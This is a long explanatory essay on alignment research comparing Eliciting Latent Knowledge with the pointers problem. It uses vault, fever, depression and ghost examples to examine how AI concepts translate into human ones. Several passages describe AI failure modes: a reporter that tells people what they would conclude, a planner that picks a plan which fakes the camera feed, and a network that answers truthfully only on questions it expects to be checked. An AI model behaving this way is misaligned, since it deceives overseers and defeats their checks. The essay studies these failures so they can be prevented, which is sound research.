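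It is less clear whether the question about the diamond meets the criterion. It does if the theft leaves some trace in the footage, for example if the robber puts a screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. With a perfect fake, the footage is the same whether or not the robber then takes the diamond, so training doesn't reward the predictor for working out which happened. The example gives 0.02 on the assumption that the predictor worked it out anyway. ELK doesn't require a reporter to reveal what the predictor never inferred, so the owner should ask about the camera as well as the diamond.

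The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later restated the problem in a way that relies less on the word "know". *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* asks whether the predictor expects to see the diamond for the usual reason, that objects tend to stay where they are, or for some other reason. Answering this requires a definition of what explains a network's prediction, which ARC did not yet have. ARC's research still focuses mainly on such explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about coming back to lead the organization, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

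### Trying to break the tie with better data

If the tie arises because the training scenarios are too easy, an obvious remedy is to find scenarios that would fool a human observer but where someone still knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of doing this and find a counterexample to each.

**A human operator supplies the labels.** A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and believes the video. A reporter that simulates this observer will report that the diamond is safe. The operator will label it as not safe, so training will push the reporter away from that answer.

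The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer. This reporter checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. It will still miss some of the operator's tricks, but the breaker can suppose that the predictor misses those too, so that the direct translator also gets them wrong. The two reporters then give the same answers again. They differ once the AI uses an attack that no human operator could have planned, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors unknown to people. The thorough observer has no variable for this property, so the reporter simulating it will answer that the diamond is safe.

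*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a more recent attempt to use evaluators of different quality, describes ELK in terms of the same two reporters. During training, the method gives a language model information about the quality of the oversight, and in deployment it prompts the model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will extend the trend from worse evaluators to better ones until it reaches the truth. By ARC's worst-case standard, the training data still doesn't distinguish between the two reporters, because a model that extended the trend only as far as the best human evaluator would fit the same data.

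**AI assistants improve people's understanding.** If people lack the concept that an attack exploits, AI assistants might help them acquire it by running experiments, proposing hypotheses and checking arguments. Existing proposals for keeping such assistants honest include debate between AIs and breaking tasks into parts that a person can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. The operator could then carry out and label attacks that nobody had understood before.

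Their counterexample is that gradient descent and science are different ways of learning, and nothing guarantees that they reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For instance, predicting how a protein folds may take much less computation than explaining why it folds that way. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, explains that people might understand everything eventually, but not within the amount of computation that a competitive system allows. The bad reporter now simulates the best-informed people that this much computation can produce. It matches every label they can supply, but fails when an attack uses something only the predictor has learned.

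Nobody has shown that such a gap must exist, so this counterexample is easy to doubt. Christiano and colleagues say a builder could defeat it by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They know of no such argument, and under their rules a plausible gap is enough to reject the strategy. For someone deciding how to train a particular system, the size of the gap would matter much more than whether one is possible.

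The third strategy, *imitative generalization*, removes the gap by letting people use what gradient descent finds. It searches for changes to a person's world model that would let people, with AI assistance, make the best predictions, and it penalizes changes that people find improbable. If this worked as intended, people would learn how transistors behave and keep their familiar concepts of diamonds and robbers. They could then run the vault with the best model available and label what happened.

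The counterexample to this is *ontology mismatch*. The model that predicts best may contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. In the example above, people who adopted such a model might forecast the video almost perfectly, but they could label only the footage itself, because the model would have nothing corresponding to "safe", "stolen, camera honest" or "stolen, picture faked". Or the model might have a variable called "diamond" that represents something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

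ARC suspects that better data alone can't solve ELK, and that training will also need a penalty based on the reporter's internal structure. The contest announcement allows for one exception, a set of checks that a dishonest reporter would need too much computation to pass. Ontology mismatch is a problem for both approaches, because people need to know what a correct translation looks like before they can reward one.

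This might still be easier than discovering the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, along with a program that turns its output into video. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who were given it could watch themselves in the video while examining the variables behind it, and might find the right correspondence in a few years. It might then be obvious that it was right. But Christiano and colleagues want to specify how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model. Without such a test, people would have to search for any translation that gives the right answers on the cases they can label, and the human simulator also gives the right answers on those cases.

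## Is ELK the pointers problem without a utility function?

Both problems require a map between a machine's variables and a person's, and only the pointers problem involves values. ELK therefore resembles the pointers problem with the utility function removed, but Christiano and colleagues make a narrower comparison. They write that the pointers problem is, from their perspective, "essentially equivalent to ontology identification", which is only one part of ELK. They place the focus of the pointers problem midway between older work on ontology identification and ELK.

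"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defines ontology identification as the special case in which the trained network does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so that the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. The formal statement of ELK assumes much less, and mentions neither world models nor latent variables. It starts from any network, training loss and optimization algorithm. The network might generate video, predict people's labels for images or choose actions for a reward. A solution must make the network also answer questions, using few extra resources, without ever giving an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

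The utility function is also less central to the pointers problem than the comparison suggests. *The Pointers Problem* distinguishes "pointers to values" from pointers in general and defines the general problem. The first half of the definition is about what a person's latent variables correspond to, which doesn't require a utility function. Values come in only in the second half, which is about how to turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI.

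| | Pointers problem | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| What the set-up assumes | A person with an explicit utility function and world model, which the AI can't inspect directly | A trained network, and people who can answer easy questions about the world |
| Whose latent variables | The person's | The person's and, in ontology identification, the predictor's |
| What the person's variables map to | Variables in the environment or in another world model | Whatever the network computes; in ontology identification, the variables of its probabilistic model |
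| What counts as success | A function for each latent variable the person values, in a form that an AI can use as an objective | No answer that the network clearly knows to be worse than another |
| Typical failure | The AI optimizes the person's estimate of how good things are | The reporter simulates what the person would conclude |

The row on what the variables map to shows a real difference between the two problems. A pointer into the environment picks out the diamond itself, but a translation from the predictor's variables gives only what the predictor believes about the diamond. If a thief takes the diamond through a tunnel that the predictor missed, a reporter that answers "safe" still meets ELK's standard.

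Christiano and colleagues also set aside model splintering, which they call the "other half" of ontology identification. This is the problem of carrying a reward function from one model to another, given a partial translation between them. The partial translation is enough for ELK's narrow version, which covers only clear cases. Wentworth's definition isn't limited to clear cases, and its "if any" allows for concepts, such as ghosts, that correspond to nothing. The claimed equivalence is therefore most plausible when the person's concepts clearly apply and the pointer's target is another world model.

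### Converting one solution into the other

Christiano and colleagues state the equivalence without deriving it. The derivation below is original and uses invented numbers. As before, $z$ is the predictor's latent variables, $h$ is the person's, and $\tau$ is a correct translation, so that $h=\tau(z)$. De Blanc's $\phi$ and Wentworth's $g$ serve the same purpose as $\tau$.

Suppose first that we have $\tau$ and a utility function $u$ on the person's variables. Then $u(\tau(z))$ is a utility function on the predictor's variables, and the score of a plan $a$ is

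$$\sum_z P_{AI}(z\mid a)\,u(\tau(z))$$

The predictor supplies the probabilities, and the person supplies the values. This avoids the choice Wentworth describes between a person's model that may predict badly and a machine's model that lacks the variables the person values. It works only if $\tau$ covers every variable that $u$ depends on and remains correct in the situations that the AI's plans would bring about.

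For the other direction, take any yes-or-no question $Q$ about the person's variables and define a utility function $u_Q$ that is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. Its expected value is

$$\sum_z P_{AI}(z\mid o)\,u_Q(\tau(z)) = P_{AI}(\text{yes}\mid o)$$

which is exactly the probability that the direct translator reports. A method that solves the pointers problem for every utility function therefore answers every yes-or-no question. It also answers questions with more possible answers, since we can split these into yes-or-no questions.

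The word "every" is essential because a pointer for one utility function usually doesn't recover $\tau$. Suppose the diamond can be in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, and the owner's utility is 1 in the first case and 0 in the other two. If ten of the predictor's states have the diamond outside the vault, a translation could assign each of them to the pack or to another country, which gives $2^{10}=1024$ translations with the same $u(\tau(z))$. An AI could protect the diamond perfectly using any of these translations and still be wrong about where a stolen diamond had gone.

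A second question, whether the diamond is in the robber's pack, would settle the matter. If the owner thinks the police might still catch the robber, the utility function could also settle it by giving each location a different value, say 1, 0.5 and 0. In general, $u(\tau(z))$ recovers $\tau$ exactly when $u$ assigns a different number to each of the person's states. Real utility functions rarely do this, because people are indifferent to most details of the world.

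A full translation is therefore equivalent to having pointers for all utility functions, and stronger than having a pointer for one. But these derivations start from a finished solution to one of the problems. They don't show that the two problems are equally hard to solve from the available evidence, which is choices and rankings for learning values, and labelled answers for training a reporter.

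### Two plans for one diamond

The SmartVault example shows that the two problems also have the same typical failures. Let the owner's utility be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, and suppose the planner compares two plans. The guard plan keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.95, and the camera shows any loss. The theft plan feeds a stored picture to the camera and leaves the diamond safe with probability 0.02. Each plan is a list of motor commands that the owner can't understand.

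With the same beliefs as before, the owner thinks the diamond is safe with probability about 0.999 if the video shows it, and 0 if the video shows an empty pedestal. If $q$ is the probability that a plan's video shows the diamond, the owner's expected estimate is about $0.999\,q$. The guard plan has $q=0.95$ and the theft plan has $q=1$.

| How the plans get their scores | Guard plan | Theft plan | Winner |
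|---|---|---|---|
| The owner judges the list of commands | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither |
| The owner, or a human simulator, judges the predicted video | 0.949 | 0.999 | Theft plan |
| The direct translator reports on the predictor's variables | 0.95 | 0.02 | Guard plan |

In the first row, people rank actions instead of pictures, a fix that Wentworth considers for the hidden killings. This doesn't reward fakes, but the owner can't recognize a good plan either, because all incomprehensible plans look alike. The second row depends only on how likely the video is to look right, so even a fake that works only 96% of the time would beat the guard plan.

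The score in the second row has the general form

$$\sum_o P_{AI}(o\mid a)\sum_h P_H(h\mid o)\,u(h)$$

The predictor forecasts what people will observe, and the person's model gives an estimate of how good the world is from those observations. This estimate is the human simulator's score when $u$ is 1 for a safe diamond. It is also what the AI optimizes in Wentworth's story, where people judge whole worlds from pictures and $u$ covers everything a person cares about. "Optimizing the estimate" and "simulating the human" are therefore the same mistake.

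Removing the utility function from the problem statement also doesn't remove the pressure to deceive, because an owner who runs the plan with the highest probability of "yes" is maximizing $u_Q$. The planner will search for plans that the reporter scores well, and these can include bad plans that look good because of the reporter's errors.

Suppose a reporter is accurate except on one plan in a million, a theft plan that it scores at 0.999 instead of 0.02. Its average error over randomly chosen plans is about one in a million, so random tests would almost never reveal a problem. But a planner that tries a million random plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one such theft plan, and with ten million plans the chance is over 99.99%. If the planner finds one and no honest plan scores as high, it will choose the theft.

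A limit on the worst error would also limit how much worse the chosen plan could be than the best one. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one, the plan with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best plan. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a best plan that works 95% of the time, the chosen plan would work at least 85% of the time. This is one reason to care about a reporter's worst-case error even if nobody expects to see it on typical plans.

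### What the utility function contributed

A utility function indicates which variables matter. An AI that works for the diamond's owner needs a pointer to the diamond's location but not to the colour of the robber's shoes, and it can ignore anything its plans would not change. A general reporter has no utility function to guide it, so it should answer any question that people understand and that has a clear answer, including what colour the shoes are, if the answer is part of the predictor's latent knowledge. Without a utility function, the problem therefore requires more translation than protecting one diamond does.

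A utility function also determines how much an error matters. If a translation confuses the robber's pack with a foreign country, the owner in the example loses nothing, yet ELK counts this as a failure when the predictor has latent knowledge of the right answer. Conversely, a 0.1% error in the probability that a guard has died might be unacceptable, while the same error about the diamond would be trivial, but ELK doesn't distinguish the two. Counting only answers that are clearly wrong and that the network had the latent knowledge to get right makes progress easier to judge, but people must still decide which mistakes are acceptable.

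The biggest simplification is that nobody has to infer values from behaviour. The AI helper couldn't tell from the two parents' choices whether each cared about the fever or only about the number on the thermometer, but both parents would answer the question "Does the child have a fever?" the same way. After the hot tea, an honest reporter would tell each of them that the probability of fever is about 10%. Each could then decide about the medicine using their own values, without the helper having to find out what those values were.

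Researchers who try to learn values by modelling human irrationality still need a translation. Even a perfect account of a person's biases would yield a utility function over the variables in the person's model of the world, and the AI would have to find those variables in its own model. If researchers had a good translation, they might do better to let the person ask questions, and skip much of the work of modelling biases. ELK is also ambiguous, because the training labels fit both a reporter that translates what the AI knows and one that simulates a human's answers, but this ambiguity is about what the reporter does, not what the person wants.

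### Does good prediction require latent variables?

Describing the problem as translation assumes that there is a world model to translate. Wentworth's idealized person has an explicit one, and so does the predictor in ELK's test case. Christiano and colleagues are less inclined than earlier writers to assume that a trained network will contain anything like this. People also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that they apply it to learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

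A predictor can work without the variable a person asks about, as the model of the sick child did without a fever node. Such a predictor provides only the readings, so $\tau$ can only be a function of them. The best translation would then infer the fever from the readings, as the parent does, so the direct translator and the human simulator would be the same reporter. Anyone can add a fever node to the model without changing its predictions. The predictor then behaves *as if* it had a fever variable, but the variable contains no information that the parent lacks.

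Some well-known theorems establish only this kind of as-if model. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this doesn't show what the agent has learned about its actual environment, since we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They also criticize the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and such a policy could take the same action in every state. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* raises the related question of whether a system that robustly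 steers distant parts of the world must have the internal structure of an agent.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They consider an agent that accepts a wide range of goals with several steps and achieves each one nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They show how to recover, from the agent's choices alone, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Their method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the goal might be either to turn left first and then reach the target state at most $k$ times in 100 tries of the action, or to turn right first and then reach it more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the option more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.3, its first move will switch from right to left as $k$ increases, at a value near 30.

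For a transition probability $P$, goals with up to $n$ steps and a failure rate $\delta$ relative to the best agent, the error of the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P=0.5$ and a perfect agent, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

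Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help people oversee systems that know more about the world than they do, and cite the ELK report as an example of that difficulty. The guarantee helps less with ELK than this suggests, because the method assumes the translation that ELK is meant to find. To use the method, someone must state goals in terms of particular states, and the agent must understand those goals as intended. If the agent took "diamond in the room" to mean "diamond on camera", the method would recover accurate probabilities for the camera image. Richens and colleagues note that their proof covers only environments that the agent observes completely, so they can't say what an agent would otherwise have to learn about latent variables. They also note that it shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not how the agent uses it.

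Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and may act at random. The theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent has to know the underlying probabilities to choose the easier goal, although it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes adds that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. When all states look alike, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about the states behind its observations.

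The SmartVault resembles this second case. Its predictor and planner together form a system that pursues goals, but both those goals and the predictor's training loss concern footage. Neither theorem guarantees that the system represents where the diamond is. Cifuentes leaves open which facts about the hidden states one could still recover from an agent with such goals, which is close to what a designer of reporters would want to know.

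Experiments also give reason for doubt. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them accurately, even in systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of gravitational force. A network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should have learned this easily, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of data. The network may have learned to predict orbits without representing Newton's law of gravitation, much as Kepler predicted them without knowing it.

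Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on the board game Othello. On new tasks, the networks tended to generalize according to which moves were legal next, and less according to the full board position. A network needs to know the legal moves to predict the next move in a game. A vault predictor with the same tendency would treat two situations alike whenever they led to the same footage. However, the test measures only how a network extends what it has learned to new tasks, so a network could fail it and still have the board or the forces somewhere in its internal state.

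These results don't defeat ELK, because it aims only to elicit what the predictor knows. A predictor might forecast a calm picture during a robbery using a shortcut such as "after commands of this type, the picture stays the same", without having a variable for the robber. The shortcut would still track tampering, so a reporter could use it to answer a question about the camera, but the reporter would have nothing to translate for a question about the robber. The questions a reporter can answer therefore depend on what the predictor had to work out to predict the footage.

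It can even be unclear which of the two parts contains the variable. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people are looking for. Richens and colleagues see the same ambiguity in interpretability research, where a tool trained to read a network's state may itself contain part of the world model it appears to find. With a flexible enough $\tau$, one could find a fever variable in a network that has only thermometer readings. This would be an error in the pointers problem too, but there, unlike in ELK, a pointer into the environment can target the fever itself even if no machine represents it.

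### Networks that learn or plan internally

Ontology identification assumes that the predictor does inference in a single model of the world. Christiano and colleagues tentatively name *learned optimization* as ELK's other main difficulty, in which the trained network runs its own search or learning process that can create new knowledge in a new form. They see the two difficulties as loose types of counterexample and doubt that anyone can draw an exact line between inference in a world model and these harder cases. This is partly why they chose a new name for their report after considering "narrow ontology identification".

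In one such case, the predictor identifies the objects in a scene and trains a small special-purpose model to simulate how they interact. This inner model has its own latent variables, which may differ from one video to the next. A fixed translation of the outer network's variables would not cover them, so the reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem for each video. It might instead learn to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call this a "meta-human-simulator". The original mistake would then recur in the inner reporter, where the designers' training method may not be able to correct it.

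In another case, the network contains an inner model and uses it to plan. It might have something like a notepad for calculations, and choose what to calculate by predicting which steps will lead to the lowest loss. A capable enough network could detect whether a question might have appeared in training, then answer all such questions well and the rest badly. It might have a perfect translation between its own concepts and ours, but use that translation only when someone could check the result.

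Solving the pointers problem would supply $\tau$, but a network that plans its answers also needs an incentive to report what $\tau$ gives. The pointers problem doesn't cover that incentive, because Wentworth treats getting an AI to follow its objective as a separate problem.

Christiano and colleagues sketch some ways to deal with learned optimization. With imitative generalization, people might learn the inner model directly and then apply ELK to it. Alternatively, training could require the network to provide evidence that an answer is good, and the inner process might have to solve ELK for itself to produce that evidence. They say these ideas are preliminary. If they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would expect their current methods to fail on large enough models that do learned optimization.

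Christiano reached ontology identification through this harder problem. He first worried that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals, and considered learning what such an agent knows instead of training the agent itself. The remaining obstacle was that people might not understand the agent's knowledge even if they had it. They might be able to make every prediction the agent could and still be unable to tell which of its plans were dangerous.

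He and his colleagues put ontology identification first because they thought it would be very hard to study the cases with inner learning without a solution to the simple case. They were also wary of research that works on one difficulty by assuming the other is solved, since important problems could fall between the two. They said they didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If the figure is 5%, and the pointers problem is equivalent to ontology identification, solving the pointers problem would leave 95% of that difficulty.

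## Human concepts with no clean counterpart in the predictor

Even a predictor with a single, stable world model may contain nothing that matches some of a person's variables. The person may believe in ghosts, or may use one word for several things the predictor represents separately. The translation $\tau$ then has no obviously correct value. Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these cases by limiting the questions a reporter has to answer, but the pointers problem has no such limit.

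### Narrow elicitation

*Narrow elicitation*, the limited version of ELK, covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening in the world. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts, so important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues would start with this version regardless, but they think there is a good chance that it is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. ARC sketches a procedure for delegating decisions this way. As long as the world is going well, it is clear whether people are safe. Once it becomes unclear whether someone is alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and people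 can reject the plan that led there without settling the question.

This argument is more convincing for "alive" than for "happy" or "healthy". Doctors and families already disagree about some patients for reasons unrelated to any AI plan. The argument works best if people can keep judging such cases themselves and only need the AI to avoid creating many new ones.

### Why things look normal

Christiano and colleagues most want to learn from a reporter the causal history behind a reassuring picture. Suppose the predicted footage shows people living ordinary lives. The expected explanation is that the AI met their needs and a working camera recorded the result. But the camera might be pointing at a film, the figures might be automata, or they might be the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each alternative, the footage looks normal only because someone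 worked to make it look that way.

The reporter has to distinguish the expected explanation from all others. If the expected explanation is false, the reporter doesn't have to describe what happened instead, and may even attribute it to chance.

People's understanding determines which explanations they expect. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7, nobody looks for a reason beyond chance, so a reporter that answers "chance" passes even if tiny machines in Bob's brain tipped the choice. If Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says Paris, people assume that he learned it and is answering honestly. If a machine had instead taken over that part of his brain and produced the word, saying that he answered from memory would be clearly wrong.

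Narrow elicitation therefore can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to devote their time to making paperclips five years later, and nothing along the way looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope to handle this by comparing what the viewer would want after different advertisements. If the viewer would have rejected paperclips after almost any other advertisement, the AI should give little weight to the one future self who wants them. They aren't sure that an AI could answer questions about so many alternative histories.

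### The chair, the strawberry and the miasma

Suppose a predictor describes a room as constantly changing fundamental fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The predictor's description contains no lasting object, but the right answer is still yes, because the person's idea of a lasting chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone had secretly swapped it for an identical chair in between, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, the reporter would be clearly wrong to say that the chair had simply stood there.

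A chair replaced piece by piece raises the ship of Theseus puzzle of whether it is still the *same* chair. Christiano and colleagues don't need to solve this, because the person can already learn what happened from the causal history. But an AI with the goal of preserving the chair needs an answer. For example, if the owner values the chair because their grandmother built it, the AI has to know how much of the original wood must remain, and only the owner can decide that.

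A strawberry that an AI assembles from scratch raises a similar question, since people have no exact rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Here too, they can ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant descended from one that existed before the AI did anything unusual and was clearly a strawberry plant. For the assembled object, the best explanation in human terms may be that something beyond people's understanding happened. Someone who wants fruit from a plant can reject it on that basis, but someone who asked only for "a strawberry" still has to specify whether an assembled one is acceptable.

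Miasma is a harder case because the concept belongs to a false theory. In this example, people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such a pattern, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present. If a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say no, because the poison only happened to produce the same pattern. "Miasma" thus refers to whatever usually makes people fall ill together.

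Causal history settles both of these cases, but others are less clear. Suppose the air at the party is full of the virus, but nobody falls ill because all the guests are vaccinated. It is hard to say whether miasma is present. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training strategy over a wrong answer about miasma, since people's idea of it supports few clear statements. They consider what the AI should say a question for philosophy, not machine learning. But a person might give the AI the goal of keeping their home free of miasma. An air filter would remove the virus, a vaccine would prevent the illness, and perfume would mask the bad smell that people took as a sign of miasma. The person would probably choose between these only after learning about viruses.

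### Depression and model splintering

Demski's follow-up to Wentworth's post, *The Pointers Problem*, discusses depression as a useful concept that may not refer to any single thing. People talk about depression as if one hidden condition produced a person's symptoms. Many psychologists think there is no such condition, only a set of problems that reinforce one another. A model with one variable for all of them may still be shorter and faster to run. The variable is then just a convenience for making predictions, but people treat it as a real thing that they want to get rid of.

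Suppose that people can't keep all the links between problems such as poor sleep and low mood in mind, so they treat depression as a single hidden cause of them. An AI models the links but has no variable for depression. The AI's model is the better guide to treatment. If poor sleep worsens mood, treating sleep will also improve mood, but the people's model predicts that treating sleep alone would leave mood unchanged. The AI therefore shouldn't plan with the people's model, and it also shouldn't aim to convince them that depression is gone. Narrow elicitation helps prevent such deception, because asking the AI why patients look well distinguishes those who have recovered from those who have learned to hide their symptoms.

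Agreement on clear cases doesn't settle whether a partly recovered patient is still depressed. In an invented example, depression has five symptoms, each present or absent, which makes 32 patterns. Everyone agrees that people with no symptoms or one are not depressed, and that people with four or five are. That covers 12 patterns and leaves 20, so $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways of translating patterns into "depressed" or "not depressed" agree on every clear case. Among patients who start with all five symptoms, treatment A leaves each with two, while treatment B removes all five in 70% of patients and does nothing for the rest.

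| Who counts as depressed | No longer depressed after A | No longer depressed after B |
|---|---|---|
| People with three or more symptoms | 100% | 70% |
| People with two or more symptoms | 0% | 70% |

Both definitions fit everything that people agree on, but they rank the treatments in opposite orders. A reporter can state how many symptoms each patient will have and leave the choice to the patient. An AI whose goal is to reduce depression needs one of the definitions or some other way to choose. The patient might also stop caring about the word "depression" and care about each symptom separately, which Demski allows for.

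Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. Let $R$ be a reward function on the states of an old model. Let $q$ map each state of a more detailed model back to its old description, wherever it has one. An extension $R^*$ to the detailed model has to agree with the old rewards:

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))\quad\text{for every state } e \text{ that } q \text{ covers}$$

The reward function splinters when several natural extensions satisfy this condition but disagree about the other states. In the example, $q$ translates only the 12 clear patterns, and the two definitions of depression give two extensions. Narrow elicitation does not need to address splintering, because it occurs only where $q$ is undefined.

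*Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a label for features that usually occur together. Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. It is a judgement call whether a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever counts as happy. People could extend the word to cover the program or invent a new term for it.

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the term for the ability to extend a concept or goal safely from the context that defined it to a more general one, which they argue AI alignment requires. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong placed all such extensions on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it isn't clear what anyone should do.

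One reader objected that Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers two events that call for different precautions. A system may replace its features as it learns, or it may keep them and encounter something unlike its training data, as when a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs sees a white cat. A predictor that has finished training mainly faces the second. Armstrong thought that remedies for one might work for the other, and suggested that an AI should ask people or act cautiously whenever its reward function splinters. But asking helps only if people have a preference they haven't yet expressed, and their preferences may be undefined.

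### Ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. ARC's approach to miasma might rescue some talk about ghosts. If a draught makes the noises that a family attributes to its ghost, a reporter could perhaps say that the ghost was active last night. But this would mislead a family that uses "ghost" to mean a dead ancestor rather than whatever makes the noises. In either case, nothing about the draught corresponds to the ghost's happiness, which is what the person values. A family that learned the draught made the noises would still not know what to want instead.

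Demski considers a society whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors, to show why the absence of ghosts might not leave an AI with nothing to do. Its members justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives on these grounds. This need not be a problem if they already know how they would change their views on learning the truth, because the AI could learn that too. In the hardest version, they would not know what to do and would not trust their own first reaction. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, keep only the values that never depended on ghosts, such as beauty and physical pleasure, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose, and calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

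One commenter doubted that minds like this are common, because most people's values don't depend on a single belief. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will go on protecting their family. Another commenter thought the problem also arises in less extreme cases, which would make it milder but much more common. A person who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, what the AI should do depends on which of these motives it follows, and the person may never have had a reason to separate them.

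### Should a failed translation return an error?

In the comments under Wentworth's post, Wentworth and Demski disagreed about what to do when a human concept has no match in the predictor. Wentworth thought that a general method for matching the variables of two models probably exists, provided it can sometimes return an error. For "ghost", it should report that there is no match instead of supplying a wrong one. Demski doubted that anyone could find such a method, or needed to. He argued that people often discover that something they value isn't part of the world, and that they have standards for how to respond. He thought an AI should learn the responses that people endorse on reflection, rather than have its designers impose one.

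Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, so he and Demski disagree less than it first appears. But Demski's point also applies to detecting errors. "Ghost" clearly has no match. For depression, a method would have to identify which definitions are reasonable before it could return an error on the 20 disputed patterns, and that again depends on what people mean by the word.

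How much this matters depends on how often translations fail. Wentworth expected relatively few errors if different minds naturally arrive at the same concepts. His later work on natural latents, a mathematical account of such concepts, is meant to explain when minds do so. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 forum post, criticises this work for repeatedly using examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely dealing with friendship or loyalty. A commenter proposed honesty as a test. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call its owner dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. Another commenter replied that "honest" already contains a judgement that the behaviour is good. If so, a predictor could represent every fact about a wartime ambush and still not settle whether it was dishonest. Success with dogs and trees is therefore weak evidence that human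 values will translate with few errors.

An error is also much easier to handle in an answer than in a goal. A reporter can report that a question has no clear answer and leave the decision to the person, but an AI choosing a plan must give the unclear outcome a score. If it leaves errors out of its average, a treatment that removes every symptom in 1% of patients and leaves the other 99% with two symptoms scores 100%, because all the patients with a clear result are well. If it counts errors as failures, a treatment that reduces every patient's symptoms from five to two scores zero, the same as doing nothing, although many patients would much rather have two symptoms than five. No scoring rule is right for everyone, so the AI needs information about how the patient values partial recovery.

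Eliciting latent knowledge and the pointers problem therefore differ mostly in ambiguous cases, where several translations fit everything that people agree on. Narrow elicitation can leave the choice of translation to the person asking, while a solution to the pointers problem must include a way to make that choice or to find out how the person would make it.

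## When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Narrow elicitation assumes that clear questions have a correct translation $\tau$, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't explain why one should exist. They thought a better philosophical account of how two models of the same world correspond might help solve ELK, though they weren't sure it was necessary.

Philosophers had reasons for doubt long before machine learning. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, a collection of attached rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and watching the speakers doesn't settle which. In 1975 Quine similarly asked whether every scientific theory has a rival that makes the same predictions, contradicts it and isn't just the same theory in different words. Swapping "electron" and "molecule" throughout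 a physics textbook doesn't produce such a rival, because translating the two words back restores the original.

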